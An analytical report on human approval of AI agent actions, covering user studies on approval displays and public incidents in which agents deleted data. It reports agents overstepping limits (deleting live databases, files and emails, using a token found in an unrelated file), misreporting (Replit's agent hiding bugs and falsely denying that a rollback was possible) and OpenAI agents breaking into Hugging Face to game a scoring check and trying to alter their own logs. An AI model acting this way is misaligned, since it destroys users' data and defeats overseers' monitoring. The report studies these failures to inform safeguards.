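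Standing rules did worst, mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the overreaching actions that came up. Part of the difference may come from recruitment, since Yan assigned all later recruits to this group. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task didn't require but few people would mind.

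Salerno and colleagues warn against letting software learn rules from a user's past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference.

There is less evidence on replacing many small decisions with a few larger ones. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirmation at points within a task with confirmation only at the end, which it describes as dominant in current systems. Its 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, according to Salerno and colleagues, but this preference doesn't show that people catch more harmful actions. Approving a plan also leaves the details to the agent. An employee could reasonably have approved the plan "find the duplicate lamp order and refund it", and the agent would still have refunded order 4139.

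### Showing effects before approval

The evidence for showing people what an action will do is more direct. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each make 12 approval decisions, half of them about actions that broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the prompt alone doesn't reveal the problem.

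| What the person saw | Unsafe actions approved | Acceptable actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect lowered unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may not have helped. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

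The last display took about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description. Over 50 prompts that would add roughly 14 minutes, and people might stop reading long before then. The study's statements were also correct by design. When Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor that would have to produce them, it detected 89% of violations, so a person would get no warning about the other 11%.

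A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record that a web-browsing agent shows its user. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy barely changed, and they were more confident in the agent when they had missed an error. In an earlier round with the original display, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the cart contained only two. Showing the effects of an agent's actions helps only if the display takes them from the actual state, such as the contents of the cart, rather than from the agent's account.

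### Actions that can be undone

When actions can be undone, safety depends less on the person's attention at the moment of approval. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, 35% being able to see what the agent does, 34% firm limits and 19% a way to undo or contain mistakes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be undone, and one of their interviewees relies on backups and version control so that actions can be reversed. Neither study tested whether these measures reduce harm.

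The container gate described earlier provides stronger evidence, because restoring the previous state after a bad command sharply reduced the share of tasks that ended in harm. But this worked because a model inspected the effects immediately. The shop had half an hour to cancel the lamp refund, and nobody noticed the mistake for five weeks.

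## Incident reports

In four publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, an agent deleted data that its user had not asked it to delete. Each user had relied mainly on written instructions, which the agent violated. How much data the users recovered depended on backups and undo functions that existed before the agent started.

| Incident | Check before the action | Check during the action | When the user noticed | Recovery |
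|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A written freeze on all changes | None reported | Within about a day | Data restored |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | A request in the chat to wait for approval | The user's stop messages, which failed | While it happened | Emails went to the trash or archive |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Written rules, and a test that the access token was valid | None; the deletion took nine seconds | Within ten minutes | Data restored after three days |
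| Claude Code, September 2026 | An instruction to leave the live files alone | None reported; the deletion took 103 seconds | When the agent reported it | File history lost, no remote backup |

### A freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours in July 2025 building an app with Replit's AI agent. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes his complaint of 17 July that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and lying about a test. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

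The "code and action freeze" in force at the time was only a text instruction, although Fortune (2025) describes it as a protective measure against changes to live systems. According to SaaStr, the users had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but Replit's platform had no way to enforce it. The users also hadn't realized that the preview and live versions of the app shared a single database.

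The agent then claimed that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. This was false, but Lemkin seems to have believed it at first. Replit's introductory documentation, quoted by The Stack, described a rollback function that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive soon announced separate databases for development and live use, which would have prevented this deletion whatever the agent did. SaaStr still doubted that the changes made a real freeze possible.

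### An instruction that dropped out of the conversation

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had used the open-source agent OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, and to do nothing until she approved. It began clearing out emails in bulk.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that her real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, so the software compressed the earlier conversation and lost her instruction. She wasn't sure this was the whole cause, because she might also have missed a standing instruction to "be proactive" when she removed others like it. If she is right about the compression, the weeks of success on the test inbox could not have revealed the problem,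 because that inbox was too small to trigger it. A login that could read email but not delete it would have prevented the deletions regardless of the inbox's size.

Yue used her phone to tell the agent to stop, in different words each time, and finally ran to her computer to end the program. Commenters told her that OpenClaw has a built-in "stop" command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. As of September 2026, OpenClaw's documentation lists phrases, such as "stop" and "please stop", that end a run if the user sends one as a separate message. The list may have been different in February, so it doesn't show which of her messages should have worked. A stop command isn't dependable in an emergency if the user has to find the right phrase while the agent is deleting things.

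The damage may have been smaller than the headlines suggested. The agent said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails, and users can usually recover such emails for some time. *Incident 1542* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, reports only that the agent "attempted to delete" them.

### One token and nine seconds

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the programming tool Cursor, was working in a test environment when a credential failed. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent a single deletion request to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The volume held the live database and its backups.

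The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Railway's API checked only that the token was valid. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete live data.

According to Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*), a person who deleted the same volume through the company's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Deletion requests from programs, including the agent's, took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests.

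The two accounts disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, while Abdelwahab lists narrower token types but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also believed that his newest surviving backup was three months old. He restored it, and on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. But Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, and Tom's Hardware reported that it had recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full. Crane's account, written about 30 hours after the deletion, is good evidence of how the deletion happened and of the disruption that weekend, but it was wrong about what could be recovered.

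### A clean-up that followed links to live files

The most recent of the four cases comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported on 25 September 2026 a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) adds that the developer wanted to repair software that analyzes stock options, and had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone.

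The agent did ten of its eleven jobs well. In the last, it had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. While deleting the old copy, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. Only about 7,300 of the roughly 55,550 deleted files should have been deleted. The deletion also destroyed the contents of the project's version history, leaving thousands of file names with no data. Reddit users criticized the developer for having no remote backup, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*.

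A gate that read only the command would probably have classed the deletion as a routine clean-up of a test folder. To catch the problem, it would have had to check where the junctions led or try the deletion in isolation first, as the container gate described earlier does. The ten successful jobs were weak evidence that the eleventh was safe, because an agent that ruins one job in five would still complete ten in a row about 11% of the time. The earlier jobs also may not have involved junctions.

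### An alarm that didn't stop the run

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A monitor had raised an alarm on 27 June about suspicious activity, which staff traced to the agents, but the people on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The main intrusion followed about two weeks later.

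OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", it could have responded earlier. Whether the staff's decision was unreasonable depends partly on how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless. The models were also running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the breach four days earlier, so it noticed the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents.

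The agents were trying to game a check. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, found that the agents could already produce the answers to the test but expected the scoring software to reject them as illegitimate. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also tried to alter the logs of their own actions, which could have misled a monitor that relied on those logs. OpenAI asked the two organizations to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the account of the June alarm is based on OpenAI's own report.

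### An agent's explanation of its own mistake

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It listed rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane treats this reply as a confession, but a language model can write such a list by comparing its rules with what happened, even if the rules played no part in the decision. The agent's account of its guess is plausible, but the reply alone can't confirm it.

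Yue's agent gave an answer that conflicts with her explanation that compression removed the instruction to wait. When asked about the instruction, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it", according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The agent could not have remembered a removed instruction while it was deleting emails, but it may have picked up the instruction afterward from her question. A log of the exact text the model received before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there. Researchers could also repeat the situation many times with and without the instruction.

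The agent in the September case correctly told its user that it had broken something, a useful report that the developer could check by looking at the files. Replit's agent was wrong about whether a rollback was possible, which was just as easy to check. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards.

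### Anthropic's log and the actions it says it prevented

Companies also record incidents that never become public. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, including an attempt to change the structure of a live database. It published several examples adapted from the log to explain what auto mode should block.

| Situation | What the agent did | Why auto mode should block it |
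|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Listed the shared branches, selected some by a name pattern and issued a deletion | The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings and files for other access tokens | The tokens might have been meant for another task |
| A check before a software release failed | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The release could affect systems that other people use |
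| It wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post it on an outside website | The user might consider the script confidential |

The search for tokens closely resembles what happened at PocketOS a month after Anthropic published the example. Anthropic had also described this kind of overeager behavior in its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using. Two companies reported the same failure separately, so it is unlikely to come from one company's setup. The reasons in the last column describe how Anthropic designed the classifier, not how it performed in tests. In Anthropic's own test, it missed 17% of the real cases.

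Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

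These cases show that the classifier can stop serious mistakes, if Anthropic describes them accurately. But Anthropic built the classifier and chose the three examples. Outsiders can't check whether another safeguard would have stopped the same actions, or how many harmful actions got through in the same period.

Counting blocked actions doesn't solve this. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, a customer, include at least one block, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at the 0.4% false alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its own traffic, a session with 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block, assuming that the errors are independent. Most of the blocks at Gusto could therefore be false alarms. Someone would have to examine a random sample of them to find out.

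### From cases to rates

One well-documented case can refute a claim that something is impossible. When Crane reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible. We have evals for this." The tests Abdelwahab describes cover Railway's own agent, which PocketOS wasn't using.

Even a large collection of cases can't show how often agents do harm without an attacker. The security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 such cases, but nobody knows how many agent sessions they came from or how many cases Cyera missed. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if there were a million sessions, and one in 5.3 million if there were a billion. Cyera also sells products that protect companies against this kind of damage.

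Public reports also skew toward conspicuous harm. In October 2026, for example, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season. People notice when a database or television show is deleted, and its owner has a reason to complain in public. A refund to the wrong card is more likely to end as a bank dispute, with no record that an agent was involved. Failures that go unnoticed could therefore be far more common than deletions and still hardly appear in any collection of incidents.
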